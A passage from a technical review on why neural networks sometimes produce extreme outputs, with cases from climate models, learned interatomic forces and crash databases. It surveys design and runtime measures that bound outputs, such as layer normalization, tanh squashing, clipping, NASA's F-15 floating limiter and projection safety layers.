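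All 90 networks also ran with safeguards. The researchers set several outputs to zero in the top 15 layers of the atmosphere and used a fixed temperature rule to divide cloud water into liquid and ice. The failure counts would probably have been higher without these safeguards.

### Extreme outputs on familiar inputs

A smaller experiment shows that a network can return values that are much too large even without extrapolating. In *climt-paraformer*, Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate a standard formula for convection, the rising of warm, moist air. They used a climate model with a single column of air and planned to run it for ten years in 10-minute steps.

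An ordinary network crashed the model at the start. It had already returned large, incorrect values for the upper atmosphere on test data from the same simulation as its training data. Convection has almost no effect at those heights, so the correct values are close to zero. Before training, the researchers had rescaled the values at each height to a similar spread, which probably magnified numerical noise where the real signal was tiny.

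They then forced the outputs to zero above a fixed height. With this constraint, a network of the same type followed the correct temperature and humidity closely for most of its run, but suddenly diverged and crashed after 2,620 steps, or about 18 days. An LSTM network with the same constraint began to oscillate early and crashed after 1,388 steps, or less than 10 days, although its errors on stored data had been similar overall to the first network's. Four transformers, which received between 50 and 200 minutes of past states, all completed the ten years.

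Wang and colleagues attribute the sudden crash to small errors that accumulated unnoticed until the model passed a threshold. That is plausible, but a single bad prediction in an unfamiliar state could also have caused it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require restarting the model shortly before the crash and replacing the suspect predictions with correct ones.

### Simulated atoms and learned forces

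Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move. The computer calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of simulated time, and repeats this up to millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but take a long time, so chemists increasingly train models to predict the forces instead. If a model predicts too large a force, an atom can end up much too close to another, which can start a runaway.

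Early models often failed this way. In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested nine models on a small peptide, with six runs of 2.5 million steps for each model. Seven models completed no runs, and the other two completed six and five, so 11 of the 54 runs finished. In the collapses the researchers examined in detail, the largest force on any atom rose sharply very soon after the first local error.

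In their tests on water, the average error was a poor guide to such failures. Of the nine models, GemNet-T had the smallest error in its forces, but its simulations lasted an average of only 25 of the planned 500 picoseconds (a picosecond is 1,000 femtoseconds). SphereNet had the largest error and completed every run, although it got the structure of the water wrong. Shortening the time steps did not make the GemNet-T simulations more stable, which suggests that overly long steps were not the cause.

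Each of those models was trained on data from a single substance. Many newer ones are trained on large collections of different materials, and some are much more stable. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) ran six general-purpose models on about 1,500 minerals for 50 picoseconds each. Orb and MatterSim completed every simulation, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85%. MACE and SevenNet completed about 95% of the simulations at extreme temperatures and pressures, but only about 75% for minerals with a certain kind of structural disorder.

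These failure rates include more than extreme outputs, because Mannan and colleagues also counted a simulation as failed if it finished but got a property of the mineral wrong by more than 100%. They mention physically unrealistic forces, above 100 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), as one possible cause of the crashes, but do not say how many crashes these forces caused. Two newer models with more training data, UMA and MACE-OMAT, completed every simulation. Their average errors in density were 5.3% and 6.9%, above the 2–3% that the researchers consider acceptable.

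The definition of failure matters just as much in stress tests. *MLIP Arena* (2025) heats simulated materials to 3,000 kelvin and compresses them to 500 gigapascals, more than the pressure at the centre of the Earth, all within 10 picoseconds. It counts a step as valid if the atoms still exist and their energy is a finite number, so a model can return extremely large values and still pass. *MP-ALOE* (2025) used the same conditions with stricter rules, such as requiring the energy to stay within 100 electronvolts per atom of its starting value. Models trained on one dataset completed 34.1% of the planned steps, while those trained on another with more high-pressure examples completed 69.9%. Models trained on both completed 85.9%. Few users simulate such conditions, so these figures are better evidence of the effect of training data than of how often models fail in ordinary use.

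Published results can also leave out failures. *Enhanced Sampling for Efficient Learning of Coarse-Grained Machine Learning Potentials* (2025) removed simulations from its accuracy figures when their energy became impossibly high, but separately reported how many it had removed, up to six for one training set. A study that removed such simulations without reporting the number would make its model look perfectly stable.

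### When no failures is weak evidence

Eastman, Pretti and Markland (2026) tested 15 models in *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations* and found no instability. Each model simulated one drug-sized molecule in water (686 atoms in total) for 100 picoseconds. They raised the temperature to 400 kelvin to make problems more likely, but no bonds broke and no simulation overheated. They caution that a longer run or a different system might reveal problems.

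In *Stable Machine Learning Potentials for Liquid Metals via Dataset Engineering*, Tai, Ogbebor and Freitas (2026) simulated liquid copper at 2,500 kelvin with a model trained in the usual way, on snapshots from quantum-mechanical simulations. Every run eventually failed, and the time to failure was roughly inversely proportional to the number of atoms. Their explanation is that each collision between atoms has a small chance of producing an arrangement the model cannot handle, and twice as many atoms have twice as many collisions.

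If failures occur at a constant rate r per atom per picosecond, the chance that N atoms survive for t picoseconds is

P(no failure) = e^(−rNt).

In the test by Eastman and colleagues, Nt was 686 × 100 = 68,600 for each model. A model would have at least a 5% chance of passing if r were as high as 3/68,600, or one failure per 23,000 atom-picoseconds. But Tai and colleagues note that calculating a liquid's properties takes simulations of tens of thousands of atoms over hundreds of picoseconds. At that failure rate, a simulation of 20,000 atoms would run for about one picosecond on average before failing. The 15 models may be far more stable than this, and molecules in water may not follow the same rule as liquid copper, but one short run per model is not enough to tell.

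The copper experiment also provides unusually good evidence that extrapolation caused the failures. Atoms in a hot liquid sometimes come very close together, and the usual training data contained few examples of this. Tai and colleagues made new training data by randomly displacing the atoms of a perfect crystal. When they moved atoms by at most 10% of the distance to their nearest neighbour, simulations failed above about 800 kelvin. With a maximum of 15%, they failed above about 2,000 kelvin, and with larger displacements they were stable at every temperature tested. Adding closer atoms to the training data would hardly have fixed a software bug or an unsuitable time step.

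### A direct count of large errors

Simulations reveal only the failures that grow large enough to notice. In *Atoms that Matter*, Moerman, Poltavsky and colleagues (2026) counted errors directly by comparing predicted forces with quantum-mechanical ones on about 323,000 stored structures, containing just over 3 million atoms. A model trained on more than 110 million structures had force errors of more than 10 eV/Å on 4,150 atoms, or about 0.14%.

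This percentage depends heavily on which structures were tested, since 97% of the 4,150 atoms were in highly compressed forms of nitrogen. Only about 125 were in other materials, or roughly one in 24,000 of all the atoms tested. Large errors would therefore be far rarer than the average suggests in simulations without compressed nitrogen, and far more common in simulations of compressed nitrogen alone.

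Moerman and colleagues also trained models on less than 1% of the data. These models made large errors on between 1,271 and 6,226 atoms, some on more than the original model and some on fewer. The lowest count came from a selection method that deliberately includes unusual structures. In all these models, more than 90% of the large errors were in structures with isolated molecules or chains. The training collection contains only continuous solids, so extrapolation is the most likely explanation.

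But a large error can also come from an output that is too small. Atoms in a highly compressed material can be under enormous forces, so a model that predicts much too small a force can be wrong by more than 10 eV/Å. The study does not report how many of the errors were overestimates and how many were underestimates. Kang and colleagues often observed networks drifting toward a moderate constant on unfamiliar inputs, and such a network could make large errors without ever returning an extreme value.

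### Records from robots, vehicles and medical devices

The failure on Qantas flight 72 is known to have occurred once in more than 28 million flight hours. This rate in the field can be roughly calculated because investigators could work out what had happened from recorded flight data, and airlines record their aircraft's flight hours. Public incident records for robots, road vehicles and medical devices do not allow the same calculation for learned models.

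Employers in the United States must report severe work injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The published reports contain a short description and codes for the type of injury, the part of the body, the event and the object involved, but no code identifies an extreme command. If a robot arm swings wildly inside its safety cage and hurts nobody, the employer has no injury to report. The reports also omit how many hours robots worked, and many industrial robots follow programmed movements instead of using a learned model.

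Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The reports include details such as speed, weather, road type and damage, but not the steering or braking commands the software issued or whether its inputs were unfamiliar. The agency warns that it has not adjusted the crash counts for how many vehicles each company operates or how far they drive. Many of the crashes may be unrelated to extreme outputs, because a plausible but wrong maneuver can consist entirely of ordinary commands.

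California's reports on self-driving tests came closer to providing a rate. For years, the state required companies to report the distance they drove and the number of times the automated system disengaged or the test driver took over. But the companies described the causes in their own words, and a careful driver takes over before it is clear what the car would have done. A company with cautious drivers could therefore report more disengagements than one with worse software.

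Reports on medical devices give more detail about malfunctions. The US Food and Drug Administration collects them in a database called MAUDE, with codes for the kind of problem. Some codes cover results that an extreme output might produce, such as a reading that is too high or a pump that delivers too much of a drug. But a broken sensor, a worn part or a typing error can have the same result, and the codes do not distinguish these causes from extrapolation by a learned model. The agency warns against using the reports to calculate rates, because many incidents go unreported and nobody knows how often people used the devices.

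We therefore cannot tell from these records how often extreme outputs occur in the field. Companies could collect this information without waiting for accidents by having controllers log every command before clipping, along with the input that produced it. Engineers could then count how often the limit took effect, as Sarauer and colleagues did in their climate model, and check whether the inputs were unlike the training data.

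## Which network designs keep the output bounded?

Some network designs limit the output for every possible input. The one with the most theory behind it uses layer normalization, but its limit can be very loose. Other designs give tighter limits but have different drawbacks.

### Layer normalization by hand

Layer normalization takes the values in one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. For example, a layer might have one input x and three units, which compute x, 2x + 1 and 3x. At x = 10 the values are 10, 21 and 30, with a mean of 20.33 and a standard deviation of 8.18, and they normalize to −1.26, 0.08 and 1.18. At x = 1000 the values are 1000, 2001 and 3000, and the standard deviation is 816.5. The normalized values are −1.23, 0.00 and 1.22, almost the same as at x = 10, because the standard deviation grew nearly in proportion to the input.

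If the last layer doubles the third normalized value and subtracts the first, the output is 3.63 at x = 10 and 3.67 at x = 1,000. Without normalization, the outputs would be 50 and 5,000.

As in the normalized critics described earlier, the vector of n normalized values has a length of at most √n, whatever the input. In practice it is slightly shorter, because most software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. A last layer with weights w and bias b therefore gives an output of at most √n·‖w‖ + |b|, which is √3·√5, or about 3.87, in the example. If more layers follow the normalization, the output still has a finite limit, because each layer can only stretch the vector by a limited factor and add fixed constants.

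This argument applies to any network with fixed weights in which every path from input to output passes through a normalization. The network does not have to be wide or well trained. In practice, an input so large that the computer cannot store its square can still produce an invalid number.

However, the layers after the normalization receive almost the same values for an input of 1000 as for one of 2000. If the correct outputs for these inputs are far apart, the network will usually get at least one of them wrong.

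### Paths around the normalization

A skip connection adds a layer's input directly to a later result, so even one that bypasses the normalization removes the guarantee of a bounded output. If the network above had such a connection, it would return x plus its normalized result, or 1003.67 at x = 1000.

Many transformers have a path around the normalization in every block. Each block normalizes a copy of its input, processes the copy and adds the result to the original input. The normalizations inside the blocks do not limit this sum, but a final normalization just before the output layer does, because every path passes through it.

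In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalization from trained language models as large as GPT-2 XL. The argument above does not apply to the resulting models, but their scores still have a finite limit because each input is a sequence of limited length drawn from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible inputs is finite. This second argument does not apply to a controller that receives raw measurements.

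Batch normalization does not give the same guarantee. After training, it usually subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both stored during training. With a stored mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8, a value of 30 becomes 1.25 and a value of 3000 becomes 372.5. The output can therefore grow as it would in a plain network.

Networks that run the same block repeatedly must also shrink the previous state on each pass to guarantee a bound. Suppose each pass keeps a fraction c of the previous state and adds the block's output, which normalization limits to a size of 5. With c = 0.9, the state can't settle above 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. With c = 1, it can grow by 5 on every pass and reach 5,000 after 1,000 passes. Even a bounded state can be sensitive to small disturbances. In small transformers with this structure, Buehlmaier (2026) found that a disturbance can grow during a single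 pass even close to a stable state.

### A limit set by the training data

The limit √n·‖w‖ + |b| depends on the trained weights, so it is unknown before training and changes during it. In Q-learning, this meant the estimates could diverge. Ziomek and colleagues prove that in very wide networks, the training data and the architecture determine a limit on the expected output.

Ziomek's group base their proof on the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which grows with the size of the inputs in plain ReLU networks. They show that if an infinitely wide, fully connected network with ReLU or a similar activation has one layer normalization anywhere in it, there is a constant C such that Θ(x, x) ≤ C for every input x.

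In the three-unit layer, a small change in one unit's weight changes that unit's value in proportion to x, but the normalization then divides by the standard deviation, which also grows in proportion to x. The ratio of x to the standard deviation is 1.22 at both x = 10 and x = 1000, so the effect of the change doesn't keep growing with x. Weights after the normalization multiply values that no longer grow, so their effect is limited too.

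If the normalization comes directly after the first layer's weights, the kernel depends on the two inputs only through one measure of similarity:

S(x, x′) = (x·x′/d + s) / √((x·x/d + s)(x′·x′/d + s)).

Here d is the number of input values and s is the variance of the starting biases, which was 0.01 in the researchers' experiments. For single-number inputs, the similarity of 2 to both 10 and 1000 is 0.999, so a training step at 2 moves the output about equally at 10 and 1000. In the one-weight model without normalization, a training step at 2 moved the output at 1000 about 400 times as much as the output at 2.

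The limit on the output follows in three steps. The kernel is the product of two lists of numbers, Θ(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′), so the length of ψ(x) is at most √C. The expected prediction is ψ(x)·v, where v is the shortest list that reproduces the n training targets y. The squared length of v is yᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹y, which is at most n·(max|y|)²/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of kernel values between training inputs. Multiplying the two lengths gives

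|E[f(x)]| ≤ √(C·n/λ_min) · max|y|.

The preprint by Ziomek and colleagues gives a different limit, n·√(C·max|y|/λ_min), which cannot be right for targets of every size. The prediction is linear in the targets, so multiplying them all by 100 multiplies the prediction by 100 but the printed limit by only 10. The proof bounds the Euclidean norm of the target vector by √(n·max|y|) instead of √n·max|y|. The main conclusion still holds, because the corrected limit is finite and does not depend on the input.

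The limit can be very loose. With C = 10, n = 100 and λ_min = 0.1, it is 100 times the largest training target. For a robot arm trained on voltages of up to 12 volts, the limit would be 1,200 volts.

Normalization makes large inputs similar to each other, and similar training inputs make λ_min small. For example, the inputs 10 and 1000 have a similarity of about 0.99995 after normalization. If the kernel equalled this similarity, training on these two inputs would give a λ_min of about 0.00005 and a limit of about 200 times the largest target.

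This theorem, like the one for plain networks, concerns an average over starting weights in an infinitely wide network. A single network of ordinary size may return larger values than this average.

### A normalized network that behaves like a plain one

Even a perfect fit to the training data does not imply a particular limit on a finite network's output. Ziomek and colleagues prove this by constructing a network that has layer normalization but almost cancels its effect.

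In the simplest case, the network has to pass on a single value z. Before the normalization, an extra layer turns z into the four values K, z, −z and −K, where K is a very large constant. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is √((K² + z²)/2). As long as z is much smaller than K, the standard deviation hardly depends on z, so the normalization divides by almost the same number every time. The next layer multiplies by that number again, and the result is

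z / √(1 + (z/K)²).

With K = 1000, the output is 4.9999 for z = 5, 99.5 for z = 100, and 707 for z = 1000, and it never exceeds 1000. With K = 1,000,000, the output matches z almost exactly up to several thousand, and its limit is one million.

Each of these networks has a limit on its output, but no single limit holds for all of them. If the training values never exceed 5, a network with a limit of 1,000 can have nearly the same training error as one with a limit of one million.

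The result shows only that such networks exist. The construction needs enormous constants, which ordinary training from small starting weights seems unlikely to produce. Engineers can also compute the output limit from the final weights after training and check that it is low enough to be useful. A limit of a million volts, for example, would not protect the robot arm.

### Larger proteins and unfamiliar faces

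Ziomek's group also tested whether normalization makes predictions more accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Their protein dataset has 45,730 examples, each with nine measurements and a target value for how much the protein's structure deviates from a reference. They trained on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested on the other 10% and on all the larger proteins.

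The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. For comparison, the researchers included XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Model | R² on proteins of familiar size | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization at both hidden layers | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalization at the first hidden layer | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalization at the second hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
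| No normalization | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The models performed almost equally well on proteins of familiar sizes, so that test did not reveal the gap on larger ones. The position of the normalization made no measurable difference. Errors grew with surface area in all the networks, but fastest in those without normalization.

XGBoost did worst on the larger proteins, even though its output, a sum of decision trees, is also bounded. A bounded output alone therefore doesn't explain why the normalized networks did better. They may have benefited from continuing a trend for some distance before levelling off, whereas a tree's output is flat beyond its last threshold.

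In a second test, the networks estimated age from photographs. The dataset has more than 20,000 faces of people aged 0 to 116, each with one of five ethnicity labels. The researchers trained on faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian and tested on those labelled "Others". A fixed, previously trained image network extracted features from each photograph, and the small networks learned to predict age from those features.

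Across 250 runs, the average R² on the unfamiliar group was 0.47 with normalization at the first layer and 0.42 with normalization at both layers, a difference within the margin of error. Normalization at only the second layer scored lower, and the plain network scored lowest. Two of the normalized versions trained with three times the plain network's learning rate, but the best version used the same rate as the plain network.

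This test measures accuracy more than it measures extreme outputs. The photographs had ordinary pixel values, and R² does not show how large the largest prediction was. A finite limit also may not prevent failure. In the climate model ICON, a normalized network still crashed simulations by removing more water than a cell contained.

### Six models fitted to the same two examples

The one-weight model from earlier fitted the line 2x − 1 to two training examples, with targets of 1 and 3 at the inputs 1 and 2. Five other simple models can fit the same examples exactly, but they extrapolate very differently.

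| Model | x = 3 | x = 10 | x = 1000 | x = −1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5 | 19 | 1999 | −2001 |
| Layer normalization of the values x, −x, 1 and −1 | 3.80 | 4.88 | 5.29 | −5.30 |
| Straight line squashed to between −12 and 12 | 4.84 | 11.11 | 12.00 | −12.00 |
| Gaussian kernel | 2.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Input compressed to between −1 and 1 | 4.00 | 5.91 | 6.99 | −16.99 |

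The two examples don't determine which model is right. If the true relationship is a straight line, all five bounded models are badly wrong at 1000. But if the true value levels off at 3, the tree is exactly right at 1000 and the line is off by almost 2,000.

### Squashed outputs and bounded activations

The squashed model computes a value z and returns 12·tanh(z). Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the output always stays between −12 and 12 volts. This guarantee is stronger than the one from layer normalization, because engineers choose the limit before training and changing the weights cannot alter it. The sigmoid function, which lies between 0 and 1, works the same way for outputs that cannot be negative.

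The main drawback is a weak training signal near the limit. The slope of 12·tanh(z) is 12 at z = 0 but only 0.12 at z = 3 and about one ten-millionth at z = 10. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to this slope. If z is 10 for a training image whose correct output is −3 volts, the network returns about 12 volts, and training can barely correct the mistake.

Squashing also tends to turn a huge output into the largest permitted one rather than a moderate one. If the layers before the tanh are ReLU layers, z can still grow without limit on unfamiliar inputs. The robot arm would then receive full voltage in one direction or the other, just as the squashed model in the table reaches its limits at 1000 and −1000.

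Language models have a related problem during training, when the scores they compute for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) sometimes grow out of control. One common remedy, soft-capping, compresses the scores into a fixed range. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, argue that this treats only the symptoms and leaves the cause in place. They trace the growth to an uneven arrangement of the output embeddings, the lists of weights that produce the scores, and suppress it by centering the embeddings.

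Tanh units inside the network also limit the output, but the weak training signal then affects every layer. The slope of tanh at z = 2 is about 0.07, so passing through five such units shrinks the signal to about two millionths of its size, unless large weights compensate.

Bounded functions can also replace layer normalization. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes Dynamic Tanh, which applies a learned, tanh-shaped function to each value separately and performs competitively in several transformers. Ziomek and colleagues speculate that Dynamic Tanh works because very wide normalized layers already respond to growing inputs with an S-shaped curve. The third normalized value of the three-unit layer follows such a curve, rising from −1.23 at x = −1000 to −0.71 at x = 0 and 1.22 at x = 1000.

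### Models that return to a default

A Gaussian-kernel model predicts a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs, as in the kernel regression described earlier. The similarity between x and x′ is e^(−(x − x′)²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls quickly toward zero as the inputs get farther apart. For the two training examples, the weights are −1.30 and 3.79. At x = 10, both similarities are practically zero, so the prediction is too.

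The formula derived above for wide normalized networks also applies here. With C = 1, n = 2 and λ_min = 0.39, it gives an upper bound of 6.8 on the output. The model's largest output is about 3.1, so in this small case the bound is only about twice that.

Returning to zero is safe only if zero is a safe output. In the earlier control examples, a zero command would let the stable system recover, but the unstable system's deviation would keep growing. Engineers can choose another default by subtracting it from the training targets and adding it back to the predictions, but a single constant may not suit every state.

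Kernel models also need a lot of memory and computation for large datasets. With 100,000 training examples, the full table of similarities has 10 billion entries. Someone also has to choose how quickly similarity fades with distance. If it fades too quickly, the model returns its default even for ordinary inputs. This is a particular problem for raw images, because even a familiar scene can be far from every training image.

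### Averages of training labels

A decision tree splits the inputs into regions at thresholds and returns the average training label of the region an input falls in. The tree in the table has one threshold, at 1.5. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. An average always lies between the smallest and largest labels, so engineers can read a forest's output limits from its training data. A forest trained on commands between −12 and 12 volts never outputs a command outside that range.

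The drawbacks are that a tree's prediction is flat beyond the last threshold and jumps at each threshold. A sensor reading that flickers around 1.5 would make the output of the tree in the table switch between 1 and 3. A forest has more jumps, and they are smaller, but it can't continue a trend beyond the last threshold either.

Boosted trees such as XGBoost can predict values outside the range of the training labels, because they add up corrections instead of averaging complete predictions. Suppose the label is 0 when two switches are off and 5 when only one is on, and the training data contain no case with both on. Boosted trees that each use one threshold can learn to add 5 for each switch, so they predict 10 when both are on. This is twice the largest label, even though each switch was on in some training examples. The output is still bounded, because a finite number of trees can add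 only a finite amount.

### Compressed inputs

Another option is to compress the inputs, because ordinary network layers cannot produce unlimited outputs from limited inputs. The last model in the table replaces x by c = x/(1 + |x|), which always lies between −1 and 1, and returns 12c − 5, so its output stays between −17 and 7. But inputs of 1000 and 2000 become 0.9990 and 0.9995, so compression removes almost all the difference between them.

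*Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (Mestres, Cortés and Sontag, 2025) avoids this loss by giving the network the scale separately. Its controllers must meet several conditions at once, such as moving toward a target and keeping away from obstacles. Each condition has the form A + B·u < 0, where u is the command and the coefficients A and B depend on the current state. A network learns to compute u from A and B, which can be arbitrarily large.

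The researchers divide all the coefficients by M, the size of the largest coefficient or 1, whichever is greater. They give the network the scaled coefficients and 1/M². Every input then has a size of at most 1, and M can still be recovered from 1/M². They prove that the rescaled problem has the same best command as the original under the cost function they use to choose among the permitted commands.

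The correct commands can still be arbitrarily large, however. With one condition and a single-number command, the best command is

u = −(A + √(A² + B⁴))/B.

For A = 1000 and B = 1, the best command is about −2,000, and the network's inputs are 1, 0.001 and 0.000001. For B = 0.1, the best command is about −20,000, but only the second input changes, from 0.001 to 0.0001. As B approaches zero, the correct command grows without limit while the inputs barely change, so a network with a bounded output must fail once B is small enough. The theorem that a large enough network can match the correct commands therefore applies only to regions some distance away from such cases.

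In a simulation with three obstacles, a network trained on 25,113 examples steered a moving point safely to a small area around its target from the starting positions tested. When the researchers instead used the network's command to start an exact calculation, the point converged to the target itself.

Mestres and colleagues also describe networks whose last layer projects the command onto the set of commands that meet all the conditions. A range of −12 to 12 volts can be written as two such conditions, so this design can enforce an output limit along with other conditions. The projection creates kinks in the output, and the researchers note that existing methods provide either a smooth controller or a guarantee that the conditions are met, but not both.

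### Networks with a limited slope

A Lipschitz-limited network restricts how fast the output can change as the input changes. Designers usually build one by scaling down each layer's weights so that the layer cannot stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a chosen factor. Multiplying the layers' factors gives a Lipschitz bound L for the whole network. The output can still be unbounded. For example, the straight line in the table has L = 2, the smallest value that can fit the two examples, yet its output grows without limit.

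A slope limit addresses a failure that an output limit can miss. The controller that recovered from x = 3 but failed from x = 4 had a slope of −2.5 outside its training range, and its first command at x = 4 was 7.9 in size. If its network had had a slope limit of L = 0.4 and returned zero at x = 0, that command could have been at most 1.6 in size.

The command could still have pointed in the wrong direction. With u = 0.4x, the system x′ = 0.9x + u becomes x′ = 1.3x, and the deviation grows by 30% per step. To guarantee that the deviation shrinks whatever the command's direction, the slope limit L would have to be below 0.1, which would also exclude the good controller, u = −0.4x. More generally, a network with a tight slope limit cannot learn a steep function.

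Layer normalization limits the size of the output but can make it very sensitive to small changes in the input. Without the small constant added to the variance, it turns the values 1.000, 1.001 and 1.002 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Swapping the first and last values changes each by only 0.002, but it also swaps their outputs of −1.22 and 1.22. With a typical constant of 0.00001, those outputs shrink to about −0.31 and 0.31, but the output can still change up to about 316 times as fast as the input.

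Designers can limit both the range of a network's output and how quickly that output changes with the input. If a network with a Lipschitz bound L computes z, returning 12·tanh(z/12) keeps the output between −12 and 12 volts. The slope of this function never exceeds 1, so the bound L still holds.

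## What limits can be placed around a network while it runs?

The designs described so far change the network. Engineers can also leave it unchanged and check or correct its output before it reaches the actuator. This works with any network, including one that is still learning. The simplest methods need only one or two numbers. More demanding ones need a model of the controlled system, and their guarantees depend on how accurate that model is.

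### Clipping and rate limits

Clipping needs only a lower and an upper limit for each output, and it keeps the command between them whatever the network returns. The hardware sets the widest useful limits, but as the Ariane 5 accident showed, a command within them can still do damage. Engineers can take narrower limits from the training data, but these may block a large correction in a rare emergency. They can also calculate limits from what the structure or the people nearby can tolerate, but this requires a simulation or a model of the system.

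Clipping each component separately can change a command's direction. Suppose a network outputs a command for a drone to accelerate at 6 m/s² forward and 2 m/s² to the left, and each component is limited to 2 m/s². Clipping gives 2 forward and 2 left, which turns the command from 18 degrees left of straight ahead to 45 degrees. Dividing both components by three keeps the direction but weakens the sideways part, which was within its limit and may have been there to avoid an obstacle.

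A rate limit restricts how much the command can change per step. It stops a single bad output from causing a jolt, but a persistent error still reaches full size after enough steps. It also delays good commands, and as the control examples showed, a correction that arrives late can make an unstable system diverge.

### NASA's limiter on a learning F-15

NASA used a more elaborate rate limit when it tested neural networks on a modified F-15. The networks learned in flight and supplemented a conventional controller to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) explains that a mathematical proof guaranteed bounded network weights. But the network ran on a single processor without a backup, so the engineers still planned for a "hardover", a fault that moves a control surface quickly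 and holds it there.

The engineers derived the limits from what the pilot and the airframe could tolerate. The pilot accepted at most 0.5 g sideways and 2 g vertically, relative to steady flight, when the network disengaged. The engineers also wanted to keep structural loads below 80% of the design limit.

Their first monitor checked measured quantities such as acceleration and angle of attack against fixed limits, and returned control to the conventional system if any was exceeded. In one test, almost certainly a simulation, an artificial pitch-up hardover tripped the monitor at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not trip. Larson and colleagues considered both responses unacceptable.

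The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which keeps the command inside a moving window. The command can change as fast as the actuators allow within the window, but the window follows the command slowly. For example, suppose the window extends 5 units either side of its centre, which starts at zero and can move by 1 unit per step. A command that alternates between 4 and −4 passes unchanged. If a fault makes the network command 100, only 5 gets through at first, then 6, then 7. The network stops learning while its command is held at the edge of the window. If that lasts 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional system takes over.

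With this limiter, the pitch-up hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulation, which combined a hardover with an earlier control-surface failure, the limiter reduced the peak from 11 g to about 2.5 g. The load on the forward fuselage fell from more than 200% of the design limit to well below 80%. The engineers tested hardovers at half-second intervals throughout each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

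The limiter sometimes disengaged the network when the network had no fault. This mostly happened with the largest simulated failures, when a pilot would most need the network's help. The engineers had also chosen different drift rates for each type and size of failure, and widened the limits after a failure began. They could do this because they inserted the failures themselves, but in a real emergency the limiter would not receive any information about what had broken.

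A moving window also lets slow errors through, much as the reward limits that followed a rising average did in the language-model experiments. Larson and colleagues report in a conference paper of the same title that four yaw-axis weights kept growing throughout one piloted test, and the command grew with them, though it stayed small. The limiter also had a fixed outer range to catch larger drifts.

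### Projection onto a permitted set

Limiting each component of a command separately confines the command to a box, but the safe commands may form another shape. Suppose a drone's permitted accelerations u₁ and u₂ form an ellipse, u₁²/4 + u₂² ≤ 1, and the network proposes (2.4, 1.8). The ellipse extends to 2 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Clipping the components to those limits gives (2, 1), which is outside the ellipse because 2²/4 + 1² = 2. Scaling both components down by the same factor until the command fits gives (1.11, 0.83), at a distance of 1.61 from the proposal.

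Projection instead replaces the command with the nearest permitted one, which here is (1.6, 0.6), at a distance of 1.44. The result is always permitted, provided at least one permitted command exists. But the nearest command is not necessarily the most useful, and projection can also change the direction, here from 37 to 21 degrees.

A computer usually finds the nearest point by successive approximation. Since that point lies on the edge of the ellipse, an approximation can land just outside the ellipse. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, by Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), describes a layer that avoids this by starting at the centre and moving toward the proposal in a fixed number of steps. A penalty pushes the point back when it nears the edge, and the researchers prove that with small enough steps every intermediate point is permitted.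 The layer can therefore stop after any number of steps and still return a permitted command.

The method is less accurate when the proposal is far outside the ellipse. By the published formula, ten steps from the centre toward a proposal of (2.4, 1.8) reach only about (0.84, 0.61), still 0.76 from the permitted command nearest the proposal. In the researchers' tests, a trained network's infeasible proposals were typically only about 2% outside the ellipse, and ten steps brought the average distance from the exact answer down to about 0.1 m/s².

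One experiment used the layer to fly a simulated drone through narrow mazes. A planner with a map covered the route with overlapping cells of free space, each of which also limited the drone's speed. Every 0.1 seconds, the layer computed which accelerations would keep the drone inside its current cell. The network did not receive the map and computed its proposed accelerations from 32 laser distance measurements, the drone's velocity and directions from the planner.

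Before training, every unfiltered flight hit a wall. None of the filtered flights did, but none reached the goal either. The map and the drone's measured state were enough to avoid the walls, but reaching the goal required a trained network.

After training, the researchers made 108 flights in each of the following conditions. The table shows how many reached the goal.

| Training examples | Trained and flown with the filter | Trained with it, flown without | Trained without it, flown with it | Trained and flown without it |
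|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

Only six of these flights hit a wall, all in the group that had trained on 10,000 examples with the filter but flew without it. The other unsuccessful flights ran out of time. In 72 further mazes, a network trained on 10,000 examples without the filter hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the filter prevented all the collisions, but fewer flights reached the goal.

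One reason was stalling. In one flight, the filter stopped the drone at a bend. The laser measurements then no longer changed, so the network kept making the same proposal and the filter kept reducing it to zero. A network that had trained with the filter got through this bend.

The guarantee covers only the motion the planner's model predicts. When the researchers added gusts of wind, the drone sometimes left its cell even though every acceleration was permitted.

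### Filters based on barrier functions

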